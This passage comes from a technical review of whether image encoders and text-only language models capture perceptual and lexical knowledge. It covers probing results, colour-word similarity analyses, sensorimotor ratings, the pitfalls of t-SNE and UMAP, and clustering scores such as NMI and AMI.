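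For the Binder ratings, a linear regression predicts the average human rating, and the score is the root mean squared error, in points on the rating scale.

GloVe, FastText and Numberbatch give each word a single vector, the same in every context. The language models Gemma and DeBERTa produce vectors that vary with context, so Oneata and colleagues averaged them over ten sentences that GPT-4o wrote about the object. Because these sentences might mention the attribute being probed, they also tried sentences written to avoid the object's attributes. With those, Gemma's score fell only from 44.4 to 43.8.

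How they extracted the vectors mattered far more. Gemma scored 18.8 with its input vectors for isolated words and 49.8 with the best method they found. They searched for a good method for the text models but always used the last layer of the image encoders, which may have lowered some encoders' scores.

### Scores by model and attribute

| Model | Training data | McRae×THINGS (higher is better) | Binder error (lower is better) |
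|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, untrained | none | 15.4 | 1.43 |
| Max ViT | 1.3 million labelled images | 29.0 | 1.37 |
| ViT-MAE | 1.3 million images | 35.6 | 0.94 |
| Max ViT | 14 million labelled images | 43.3 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 44.5 | 0.80 |
| Swin-V2 | 14 million images | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| CLIP, image encoder | 400 million captioned images | 48.4 | 0.74 |
| SigLIP | 4 billion captioned images | 50.1 | 0.71 |
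| GloVe | text | 39.1 | 0.89 |
| Numberbatch | text and a graph of word relations | 44.1 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa | text | 45.5 | 0.68 |
| Gemma | text | 49.8 | 0.67 |

Even an untrained network scores 15.4 points above guessing, so crude information such as colour and layout predicts some attributes. SigLIP, trained with captions, matches Gemma on McRae×THINGS. Although DINOv2 was trained only on images, it scores five points higher than GloVe and within a point of DeBERTa.

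Small differences in the Binder column mean little. Each regression was fitted to about 124 concepts, while even the shortest word vectors have 300 dimensions, which means many different sets of weights would fit the training data perfectly. When Oneata and colleagues instead used probes that classified the ratings as high or low, GloVe came out slightly ahead of DINOv2, the reverse of their order in the table.

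They also grouped the attributes of McRae×THINGS by type. Taxonomic attributes, such as "is a mammal", were among the easiest to predict, along with those about movement and taste. The image encoders generally beat the static word vectors, and to some extent Gemma and DeBERTa, even on "functional" attributes, such as what a thing is used for, and "encyclopedic" ones, such as "grows on trees". One would expect these types to suit text models, and colour and shape to suit image encoders.

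The averages hide differences between attributes. Oneata and colleagues give separate scores for four of them:

| Attribute | Swin-V2 | CLIP, images | CLIP, text | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has 4 legs | 78.5 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| Made of wood | 46.1 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 49.7 |
| Tastes sweet | 72.9 | 72.9 | 59.8 | 71.8 |
| Is dangerous | 38.7 | 44.8 | 38.9 | 51.0 |

Swin-V2 slightly outperforms Gemma on sweetness, which photographs don't show directly, but is 12 points behind on danger. Gemma does better on wood, although wood is visible. Four attributes are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that "non-visual" is too broad a label. Sweet things are mostly fruit and desserts, which look more alike than dangerous things such as tigers, rifles and poisons.

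The probe learned from GPT-4o's labels which objects are sweet. The encoder only had to place a plum near other sweet foods, which it could do from the plum's appearance. The result therefore shows that things with similar uses or tastes often look alike or appear in similar settings, and that image encoders capture enough of this similarity for a linear probe to work. It doesn't show that an encoder trained on pictures has learned what sweetness is.

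### Inference through a broad category

Testing a probe on new concepts prevents it from relying on memorised names, but the probe can still predict an attribute from a concept's broad category.

Suppose 60 of the 1,854 objects are birds, all with wings, and another 20 objects, such as bats and aeroplanes, also have wings. If an encoder recorded only whether each object was a bird, a probe could still identify 60 of the 80 winged objects with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75. Its F1 would be 0.86, or about 81 points after subtracting the score for guessing. The probe would therefore score higher than any in the table above, even though the encoder recorded nothing about wings.

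The mistakes suggest that the probes sometimes predict an attribute because related objects have it. All four models in the table predicted that kangaroos have four legs, as one would guess for an unfamiliar mammal. The two image encoders also predicted that a tablecloth has four legs. Oneata and colleagues think this is because tablecloths appear with tables, so the probe may have been detecting the table underneath.

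They raise the broader problem themselves and make a first attempt to measure it. For each attribute, they calculated how concentrated the objects that have it are in a single "supercategory" of THINGS, such as food. This concentration had a correlation with the probes' scores of 0.59 for CLIP's image encoder, 0.55 for DINOv2 and 0.54 for Gemma. For DINOv2, it accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in scores between attributes.

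That leaves a lot of variation unexplained, but we can't tell from the measure how well a probe would do with the supercategory alone. Almost everything that "tastes sweet" is food, but a probe that called all food sweet would produce many false positives. Swin-V2's probe probably had to distinguish fruit and cakes from other foods to score 72.9. It could still have done so by recognising fruit, without the model representing sweetness.

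An easy and direct baseline would be to give a probe only the supercategory, as a one-hot code, and subtract its score from that of a probe given the encoder's representations. A stricter test would stay within a supercategory, for example by training the probe for "tastes sweet" on some foods and testing it on others. For "has wings", one could train on animals and test on aircraft. A probe that had learned "bird" would fail this test, while one that had learned something about the shape of wings might pass.

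### What the averages and the word lists leave out

Averaging over photographs discards what distinguishes one squirrel from another. If the differences between photographs are independent, an average over 14 of them shrinks those differences by a factor of about 3.7. The concept vector can therefore show that squirrels usually have bushy tails, but it can't show whether the encoder recorded that one squirrel was wet or had lost its tail. The attribute that the models predicted worst, "different sizes", describes variation within a concept, and a mean doesn't preserve that. (Text models did badly on it too, so averaging can't be the only reason.)

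Labels help to build even DINOv2's concept vectors, because people chose which photographs to average by name. This complicates the claim that the encoder worked without language. Two photographs of squirrels that an encoder placed far apart still contribute to the same vector, because people call both animals squirrels. Testing a probe on single photographs would remove this help, and a large fall in its scores would mean that much of the original score came from grouping the photographs by name.

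The norms are also biased towards properties that are easy to put into words, as Oneata and colleagues acknowledge. People write "has 4 legs" but rarely describe details such as the exact curve of a tail. An encoder trained only on pictures might record such details better than CLIP does without scoring higher on these probes. The Binder ratings reduce the bias because everyone rated the same list of attributes, but that list is also made of words. Neither dataset can measure how much perceptual information an encoder holds beyond what English speakers mention.

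### How Swin-V2 was trained

The version of Swin-V2 that Oneata and colleagues used was almost certainly trained on labels, but they list it as trained without them, using SimMIM, which reconstructs hidden parts of images. On that basis they call it the best vision-only encoder, and they conclude from Max ViT's lower score that training on category labels seems to harm the learning of attributes.

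Hugging Face's download page for the exact file they name, *swinv2_large_window12_192.ms_in22k*, lists it under image classification and ImageNet-22k. *Swin Transformer V2* (2021), which introduced the model family, describes a large version with the same image and window sizes, trained on ImageNet-22k. A later training stage reuses that version's classification weights, so it must have learned to classify. The paper's label-free training stage is for a much larger version with 3 billion parameters.

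*SimMIM* (2021) offers no alternative source for the file. Its experiments use ImageNet-1K, except for the 3-billion-parameter model, which was trained on a private collection. Hugging Face's page for a smaller model in the same family, *swinv2-base-patch4-window12-192-22k*, gives code for classifying an image into about 21,000 ImageNet categories.

If Swin-V2 did train on labels, DINOv2 becomes the best label-free encoder. The claim that label-free encoders roughly match text models then holds for DeBERTa and the static word vectors, but Gemma scores 5.3 points higher than DINOv2. The claim that training on labels hurts also loses most of its support. Swin-V2 and the larger Max ViT would both have learned from 14 million labelled images, yet their scores differ by 3.7 points. DINOv2 scores between them, so architecture alone could explain the differences among the three.

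On ImageNet-1K, ViT-MAE, which was trained without labels, beat the smaller Max ViT by 6.6 points. Max ViT gained 14.3 points when its training data grew from 1.3 million to 14 million images and the number of categories also increased. Training on labels from only 1,000 categories may narrow what an encoder learns, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from more categories and how much from more images.

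### Matching the shapes of two spaces

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, tested the need for language without choosing any attributes. They asked whether a vision model and a language model arrange concepts in the same way. If "squirrel" is close to "rabbit" and far from "bus" in both spaces, and the same holds for thousands of other concepts, rotating one space could align it with the other.

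They averaged at least 100 images for each concept and represented each word by averaging over Wikipedia sentences. With the image vectors in a matrix A and the word vectors in B, they looked for the matrix Ω that minimises

‖ΩA − B‖, subject to ΩᵀΩ = I

The condition restricts Ω to rotations and reflections, which leave all distances unchanged. This makes the test stricter than the one by Merullo and colleagues, whose linear layer had no such restriction. The solution is Ω = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition of BAᵀ.

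Li and colleagues fitted Ω on 70 per cent of the concepts and applied it to the rest. For each new concept, they checked whether its name was among the 100 nearest words in a vocabulary of 79,059. They excluded ImageNet-1K concepts, on which the vision models had trained. A random choice would succeed 0.15 per cent of the time, and a baseline that used only word length and frequency reached 0.61 per cent.

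With the language model OPT-30B, the success rate was 64 per cent for ResNet, which was trained on category labels, and about 56 per cent for MAE, which was trained on 1.3 million pictures without labels. Labels helped, but MAE still placed more than half of the new concepts in the right neighbourhood. This is hard to explain if vectors learned without labels are unrelated to the way words categorise the world.

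The neighbourhoods are broad, however. Li and colleagues say that 100 words correspond roughly to a coarse semantic class. For a picture of a student union, the nearest words included "community center", "training school" and "youth hostel", and a climber's carabiner was placed among clamps and wrenches. Even in the best combination, only about one concept in 20 was matched to exactly the right word. Inferring an object's broad category, which helps the attribute probes, would also produce this pattern. Li and colleagues also used images already grouped by name, as Oneata and colleagues did.

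One of their tests is relevant to whether labels help less with perceptual words. They fitted Ω on nouns alone, then tested it on adjectives and verbs, with 1,690 candidate words to choose from. MAE scored 6.4 points lower than ResNet on adjectives (50.9 against 57.3 per cent) and 11.7 points lower on verbs. One would expect a smaller gap on adjectives if training on object names adds little information about appearance, but the test included only 157 adjectives, so the difference could easily be chance.

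### Objective, data and scale

DINOv2, like BEIT, trained without words, so its results make it less convincing that BEIT's weak captions came from a lack of linguistic supervision, which seemed a natural explanation in 2022. However, the two encoders haven't been evaluated on the same test, and they differ in training task and amount of data. Both learn to predict hidden patches in much the same way, but DINOv2 also learns to give matching vectors to different views of the same image, which encourages vectors that summarise the whole image.

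Fan and colleagues varied these factors separately in their question-answering tests. They used DINOv2's method to train models on ImageNet-1K and on web images. The ImageNet models did worse on every measure and did not improve when enlarged from 1 to 3 billion parameters. The models trained on web images kept improving with size because those images were more varied.

The training task also mattered. When Fan and colleagues trained MAE on the same web images, it also improved with size. It became better than DINOv2's method at reading charts and text but remained worse on other kinds of question. ViT-MAE's low score for attributes therefore probably reflects both its training task and its small dataset. The choice of layer may also explain part of the gap, because Oneata and colleagues used the last layer, while Li and colleagues got better results from MAE's second-to-last layer.

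To isolate language, one can compare encoders of the same size trained on the same images. These are the scores for 2 billion parameters:

| Encoder | Training images | General | Knowledge | Visual detail | Charts and text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | all, with captions | 72.2 | 48.8 | 55.0 | 36.1 | 53.0 |
| Label-free | all | 72.8 | 47.1 | 56.4 | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Label-free | those containing text (50.3%) | 73.0 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 33.2 | 53.4 |
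| Label-free | charts and documents (1.3%) | 70.7 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 40.4 | 53.7 |

CLIP's lead in the first two rows comes entirely from the charts and text column. Without that column, the averages are 58.7 for CLIP and 58.8 for the label-free encoder. Training on captions helped CLIP read writing in pictures but gave it no overall advantage on the other questions. The label-free encoder overtook CLIP even on charts once its training images contained more writing.

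This also means that "without language" isn't quite accurate. About half of the web images contain text, and an encoder that sees enough labelled diagrams and shop signs could learn that certain written shapes go with certain objects. The collection was also assembled as pairs of images and text for training CLIP-style models, so words may have influenced which pictures it contains. Training on the half without visible text would test the first possibility. If the encoder still did as well on questions about objects, the writing in the pictures would not explain its performance.

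The most direct evidence on category names comes from a linear probe on the 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Fan and colleagues' largest label-free encoder reached 86.5 per cent accuracy, the same as SigLIP, while an MAE trained on ImageNet-1K reached 76.6 per cent. Narrow lexical categories can therefore be easy to read from the vectors of an encoder trained without labels or captions.

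Language supervision may still be more efficient. The label-free encoder has 7 billion parameters, while SigLIP has about 400 million, although SigLIP saw more than five times as many images during training. Extra training on category labels also raised BEIT's captions above CLIP's with the same architecture. BEIT's 2022 result probably reflects a weakness of patch prediction on a limited set of images. Labels could correct that weakness, but better label-free training on more varied images seems able to avoid it.

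A label-free encoder can learn its groupings largely from pictures, but linking a group to its English word takes at least some examples that pair the two. Fan and colleagues note that their encoders, unlike CLIP, can't classify pictures from a list of category names without further training. Li and colleagues tried to align their two spaces without any matched pairs of images and words, and every algorithm failed. With 297 pairs, they scored well above chance.

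*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) studies this division of labour with 2,441 hours of video and speech from the daily lives of 48 children. Its models learn to match words to what is in view, using vectors from DINOv3 encoders trained without labels, some on web images and others only on frames from the children's videos. How well the models learned words depended on which encoder supplied the vectors, so the quality of vision learned without labels affects how easily a model can attach words to it afterwards.

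## Perceptual knowledge in language models

Models trained only on text predicted listed properties of objects about as well as image encoders did. Colour allows a stricter test of how much perceptual structure words contain, because researchers know how similar two colours look to people and can check whether a model's vectors for the two colour words are similar to the same degree.

### The layout of colour words

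*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev et al., 2021) applies this test to BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, three text-only models that are small by present standards. Its colour data came from 51 English speakers who named 330 colour samples. Each sample has a position in CIELAB, a colour space with axes for lightness, red to green and blue to yellow, in which distance corresponds to perceived difference. The word vectors came from short sentences such as "the skirt is red", with the same sentence frames and objects for every colour.

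For the 18 most common colour words, they carried out a **representational similarity analysis**:

1. Average the positions of the samples that people gave a certain name, to get one point per word.
2. For each of the 153 pairs of words, convert the distance d between the points into a similarity, exp(−0.001d²). A distance of 10 gives 0.90, and a distance of 60 gives 0.03.
3. Compute the correlation between the language model's vectors for the same two words.
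4. Compare the two sets of similarities using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they rank the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

This analysis trains no weights, so a good score can't come from something a probe has learned. Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the vectors to CIELAB. They scored it by selectivity, here the share of variance the map explains minus the share it explains after the colours are shuffled among the samples.

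| Source of the word vectors | Similarity analysis (τ) | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words within 1 to 3 places | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| FastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |

A τ of 0.24 means that the words and the colours agree on about 62 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The match is weak but real, since the correlations stopped being significant when the colours were shuffled. It doesn't require a large model, as FastText's static vectors did as well as BERT's best layer and better than its average layer (0.19). Even counts of the words that occur within three places of "red" or "orange" gave a significant result. Presumably writers use similar colour words for similar things, and the counts reflect this.

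The scores for the linear map are weaker evidence, although they look far more impressive. A sample's vector is the weighted average of the vectors for the names people gave it. If 40 people said "green" and 11 said "turquoise", the sample's vector is (40g + 11t)/51. As in the example with the four animals, a one-hot code for the 18 words would be enough for a good score. The map could learn from the training samples where "green" and "turquoise" belong in CIELAB, and then place a new sample by its mixture of names. Such a map would also pass the control, because shuffling scatters the samples called "green" across the space and leaves no pattern to learn. The perceptual knowledge comes from the 51 people who looked at the samples, which probably explains why simple word counts score nearly as high as BERT.

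A better control, like the random groups of animals, would keep the samples in their groups but swap the words' vectors, so that, for example, every sample called "green" gets the vector for "red". One could also fit the map without any of the samples called "purple" and then test whether it places them correctly.

Abdou and colleagues found that warm colours such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better than blue and green. They connect this with earlier research on many languages, in which people communicated warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the things people talk about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool. That habit might be reflected in text. In the linear map, however, the difference could come from how many samples each name covers. If "green" and "blue" each cover many, a vector built from those names can't indicate which green or blue a sample is. This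 could also explain the reported correlation between a sample's score and its "surprisal", a measure of how hard it is for a listener to identify the sample from its name, since surprisal is high by definition when a name covers many samples. The correlation was weak (0.12 to 0.17). The similarity analysis avoids this problem and also favoured warm colours on average, but it used only 18 words, too few to settle the question.

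Usage seemed to explain some of the differences between colour words. Words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well, while words that more often directly modify a noun matched it better. Appearing more often in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference, so the models don't seem to depend on explicit statements of objects' colours.

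The match gets worse for less conventional names. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, used 953,522 pairs of colours and names that website visitors had made up. The linear map did poorly, and worst with the most subjective names. They suggest that a model may need grounding, a link to perception, to handle such names. But people might also struggle to guess the colour of "mysterious skyscape", so without human scores, the result doesn't show that the models lack something people have.

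Much larger text models have also learned spatial layouts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that their models' vectors for stars have a curved layout, like the sky, rather than a flat one, like a chart. They leave open whether this layout arises from which stars are mentioned together in text. The word counts support that kind of explanation for colour.

### Ratings of sight, taste and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 features and compared the answers with published human ratings. Seven features, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is, aren't tied to a particular sense or movement. Six measure how strongly people experience something through a particular sense, and five measure how strongly they experience it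 through actions with a particular part of the body, such as the hand or foot.

For each feature, they tested whether a model agreed with individual people less closely than people agree with each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | text | text and images | text | text and images |
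| Non-sensorimotor (7 features) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensory (6 features) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5 features) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models never reached the human level on any sensory or motor feature, which is the main evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Gemini was trained on images and did not reach it either, so training on images was not enough. Only GPT-4 reached the human level, and it differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than training on images.

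Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of images by checking whether GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest for features that human ratings associate with sight, such as concreteness. They were, and a feature's association with sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26 per cent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of visual training is hard to isolate, because the companies disclose little about how they trained the models.

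The visual explanation does not easily account for the results on taste. Human ratings for taste and sight are almost uncorrelated (0.01), yet GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations short of human agreement on taste, while GPT-4 fell only 0.05 short. Photographs do show which things are food, but it seems more likely that a gain this large came from GPT-4 being a stronger model in general.

A low rating score may also be weak evidence of what a model's vectors contain, because the model has to convert what it knows into a number on an unfamiliar scale. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, started from GPT-4o-mini, a model that accepts images. Its ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's. After they trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 English words, the correlation between the similarities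 between words in its ratings and those in human ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised this correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the correlation for motor features also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35.

The extra training supplied only ratings, with no new pictures, tastes or movements, so the model must already have had much of the information it needed to rate the words, whether from text or images. That information need not have been about sensations. A model trained on the rating for "pasta" can give "noodles" a similar one because it represents both as food, just as the attribute probes could predict wings from "bird".

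### The same model before and after image training

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways, so a fairer comparison is between a text model and the image-trained version that developers built from it. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven such pairs in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. They asked whether training on images changes what a model knows about lexical categories, that is, which words fall under which others.

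The TaxonomiGQA test uses only text. The model reads a description of a scene, such as a dog on a surfboard, and must answer whether the scene contains any mammals. It gets credit only if it also correctly answers four versions of the question in which a wrong category, such as fruit, replaces the right one. The image-trained model did better in six of the seven model pairs.

Qin and colleagues considered two explanations. Image training might have improved either the models' knowledge of categories or their use of knowledge they already had. On direct questions about categories, such as whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs scored about the same. The arrangements of their word vectors correlated at 0.95 or more within every pair, and matched WordNet equally well before and after image training. The models differed only when the words appeared in a scene description and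 a question. In the pair the researchers examined most closely, the image-trained model separated questions about correct categories from questions about wrong ones more cleanly.

The reason may still be text rather than pictures. Image training usually includes a lot of text, much of it captions and questions about scenes, which is good practice for this test. Qin and colleagues ruled out memorised answers, since most models did little better than chance without the scene description, but general practice with questions about scenes could help without any contribution from the images.

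The image-trained model was more accurate when the members of a category look alike, as horses and other equines do, with an estimated effect of 0.52 (standard error 0.19). For the text-only model, the estimate was 0.23 (standard error 0.17) and not significant. Given these standard errors, the true effects may not differ between the two models. Things that look alike also tend to appear in similar sentences, which would give a text model some of the same advantage.

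### Ratings with a picture in view

Showing a model a picture might help it rate a word if pictures supplied useful perceptual knowledge about words. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five image-trained models, which rated about 2,100 words for concreteness on a scale from 1 to 5, and a similar number for imagery (how easily a word brings a picture to mind) on a scale from 1 to 7. The models saw no image, a blank image, or a photograph that an image search had found for either the word or a different word.

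The table gives the typical error, in points on the scale, for Qwen2.5-VL and for Qwen2.5, the text-only model of the same family.

| Words | Qwen2.5, text only | No image | Blank image | Photograph for the word | Photograph for another word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Concrete | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| Low imagery | 1.39 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 2.34 | 1.53 |
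| High imagery | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.78 |

Photographs found for a word made the model's ratings less accurate for abstract and low-imagery words and more accurate for other words. These photographs tended to raise ratings, which could explain both results, because higher ratings are wrong for abstract words but correct the errors on concrete words that the model had rated too low. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that the model learned anything relevant from the picture. Photographs found for a different word didn't consistently raise ratings, so the model seems to respond to the match between picture and word. It apparently takes the fact that a word can be pictured as evidence that it is concrete.

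Fifty human participants who rated 500 of the words also gave higher ratings with photographs, but without the same general loss of accuracy. Telling Qwen2.5-VL that the image might be irrelevant reduced its errors on low-imagery words, but the ordinary prompt worked better on concrete words.

Jiang and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the human ratings from Qwen2.5-VL's internal vectors. With no image or a blank one, the probes improved in later layers and then levelled off. With photographs, they did worse at the text positions and poorly in every layer at the image positions. The poor result at the image positions is expected, since a photograph found for "nature" shows solid, visible things, however people rate the word. The result at the text positions matters more for probing in general. Adding a photograph changed the probe results for the same word in the same model,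 so anyone who probes a model for a perceptual property needs to report what else was in the input.

### Comparisons that would point to perception

Word counts alone carry some of the structure of colour, so a probe that finds colour or size in CLIP or GPT-4 doesn't show that the model learned it from pictures. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the four-model rating study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language. If it is deeply embedded, they write, the boundary between linguistic and embodied representations becomes blurred.

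At a minimum, a researcher would run the same probe on vectors from a text-only model as a baseline and report only what the image-trained model adds. That gain could still come from more or better training text. To rule this out, one could train three copies of a language model on the same captions, one with the matching pictures, one with blank pictures, and one with the pictures shuffled among the captions. Only the first copy could learn which appearance goes with which word. If it alone improved on questions about colour, the improvement would come from the pictures.

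Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, tested whether knowledge learned from text carries over to images. They connected DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, to a frozen language model and trained only the network between them. The training examples covered narrow categories such as "parrot" but never paired a picture with "bird" as the right answer. The combined system could still identify whether a new photograph contained a bird at a rate better than chance. Neither the image encoder nor the connecting network had learned which animals count as birds, so that knowledge had to come from the language model.

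The language model's knowledge that parrots are birds was useful only if the things called birds also looked alike. The system fell to chance on the broad categories when it was trained with names shuffled among all the images, so that "parrot" might go with bandages. It still generalised when names were shuffled only within a category, so that "parrot" went with pheasants.

In a matching experiment for perception, researchers could instead remove every sentence that mentions the colour of a fruit from a language model's training text, then train the model further on photographs with captions that name the fruit but not its colour. If the model could then answer in text that a lime is closer in colour to a cucumber than to a plum, and a copy trained with shuffled photographs could not, its knowledge of colour must have come from the photographs. Recolouring the photographs would test this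 without filtering the text. If the training text describes bananas as yellow but the photographs show only blue ones, the model's vector for "banana" should move towards "blue" to the extent that it learns colour from the photographs.

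## Clusters and two-dimensional maps of embeddings

Researchers can also compare image vectors directly with each other, as in the similarity analysis of colour words. Merullo and colleagues ran BEIT, NF-ResNet50 and CLIP on images of the 50 kinds of animal from their naming test, then plotted the vectors with UMAP, using a different colour for each kind.

In the plots for NF-ResNet50 and CLIP, the points cluster tightly by animal name. In BEIT's plot, the most distinct group is animals that live in water. An untrained NF-ResNet50 puts most of the animals into one overlapping mass. Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT groups pictures by perceptual features such as habitat and flippers.

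They read this from the plot by eye and gave no score for it. The plot also doesn't show whether BEIT grouped the animals by habitat or by flippers. Most photographs of whales and dolphins show water, so BEIT could have grouped them by large areas of blue and grey without recording the shape of any animal. As with the captions, photographs of seals on land would help to show whether the group depends on the animals or the water.

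### What UMAP and t-SNE preserve

UMAP can also make groups look more separate than they are. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) explains that UMAP works in two phases. UMAP first builds a weighted graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space. It then places the points on a plane, where linked points attract each other and other points repel each other if they come too close. t-SNE, an older method, also has these two phases. Neither method is designed to reproduce the distance between two far-apart groups.

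t-SNE calculates how strongly point i is linked to point j from their distance d in the original space:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

Here σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood around point i. If you add the same constant C to every squared distance, the top of the fraction and each term at the bottom shrink by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the links and the possible drawings stay the same.

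This matters because adding a constant can make clusters almost disappear. A common measure of separation is the **silhouette score**. For each point, a is the average distance to the rest of its own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average silhouette score over all points is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for groups with hardly any gap. Suppose that points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 2 apart, which gives a score of 0.5. Adding 99 to the squared distances turns 1 and 4 into 100 and 103, so the distances become 10 and about 10.15, and the score falls to 0.015. A reader can't tell from a t-SNE map which of these two datasets produced it.

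Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, generalize this. For any clustered dataset, there is an "impostor" dataset with arbitrarily little cluster separation but exactly the same set of t-SNE outputs. They built one from gene measurements of 2,638 cells. Its t-SNE plot looked almost the same as the original's, although the impostor's points were nearly all equally far apart.

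The impostor keeps the distances in the same order, so every point has the same nearest neighbours. The t-SNE plot therefore correctly shows which cells are more alike and is misleading only about how much more alike they are. If the same holds for the animal plots, CLIP's vectors do tend to have neighbours of the same kind, but the white space between the groups doesn't measure how far apart the kinds are.

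t-SNE can also produce very different pictures from nearly identical data. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points at equal distances from each other and changed the distances by about 1 per cent at most. Different changes led to strikingly different plots. Distances between vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers are often nearly equal, so this isn't only a problem for artificial data. In another test, 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions formed two clear clusters, until Bergam and colleagues added one point at the overall mean. In so many dimensions, the mean was closer to most points than any other point was, and the two clusters dissolved.

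The proofs cover t-SNE only, but Bergam and colleagues ran some of the same experiments with UMAP:

- UMAP's plots of the real cells and the impostor looked much alike. The clusters changed position, so UMAP doesn't ignore an added constant completely.
- On the 200 nearly equidistant points, it was as unstable as t-SNE.
- A single point at the mean did less damage, although several such points could change the shape of the clusters considerably.
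- UMAP tended to place far-away outliers deep inside clusters, while t-SNE left them at the edge.

The last result is a reason to be careful with BEIT's water group, because a photograph unlike any other could appear in the middle of it.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues score the graph before the second phase draws it, to find out whether a missing or surprising cluster comes from the drawing. Precision is the share of a point's link weight that goes to points with the same label. Recall is the share of points with that label that the point is linked to. If the graph mixes the labels, no drawing can separate them. If the graph separates the labels but the plot doesn't, the second phase lost the separation.

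For BEIT, one could calculate precision twice, once with animal names as labels and once with whether the animal lives in water. The two scores need different baselines. If the 50 names were equally common, two randomly linked photographs would share a name 2 per cent of the time, whereas they would share a habitat half the time if the two habitats were equally common. Recall would be low whatever BEIT had learned, because the dataset has about 740 photographs per animal and a photograph with 30 links could reach at most about 4 per cent of the others with its name.

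### Scoring clusters against names and habitats

Researchers can avoid the drawing altogether by clustering the original vectors, for example with k-means, and comparing the clusters with labels. The usual score is **normalised mutual information** (NMI). If C is the cluster and L the label of a randomly chosen picture, then

NMI = 2 I(C; L) / (H(C) + H(L))

Here I is mutual information and H is uncertainty in bits, as in the work on probes. The score is 0 if the clusters give no information about the labels and 1 if the two groupings are identical.

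Suppose k-means splits equal numbers of seals, dolphins, rabbits and squirrels into two clusters, one with all the water animals and one with all the land animals. The four names are equally likely, so H(L) is 2 bits. The two clusters are equally large, so H(C) is 1 bit. Knowing the cluster rules out two of the four names, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The NMI with animal names is therefore 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67. With habitat as the label, H(L), H(C) and the mutual information are all 1 bit, so the NMI is 1.

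| Clusters | NMI with name | NMI with habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Seal and dolphin / rabbit and squirrel | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Seal and squirrel / dolphin and rabbit | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| One cluster for each animal | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A score of 0.67 against names doesn't establish lexical structure, because the clusters in the first row get that score without distinguishing a seal from a dolphin. The second row gets the same score for a grouping that has nothing to do with habitat. Similarly, a score of 0.67 against habitat doesn't establish that clusters follow habitat, because clusters that follow names exactly also get that score. Researchers have to score the same clusters against both sets of labels and compare the results.

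They also have to report how they normalised the score and how many clusters they asked for. For example, dividing by the larger of the two entropies gives 0.5 in the first row instead of 0.67. A k-means run with k = 2 can't put four animals in four separate clusters, so that run alone doesn't show that the vectors fail to separate them.

NMI also rewards large numbers of clusters. If there are eight photographs, two of each animal, and each gets a cluster to itself, the score against names is 0.8, although nothing has been grouped. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this by subtracting the amount of information expected by chance, E:

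AMI = (I(C; L) − E) / (½(H(C) + H(L)) − E)

Shuffling the names among eight one-picture clusters changes nothing, so E equals I(C; L) and the AMI is 0.

### Clusters from encoders trained with and without labels

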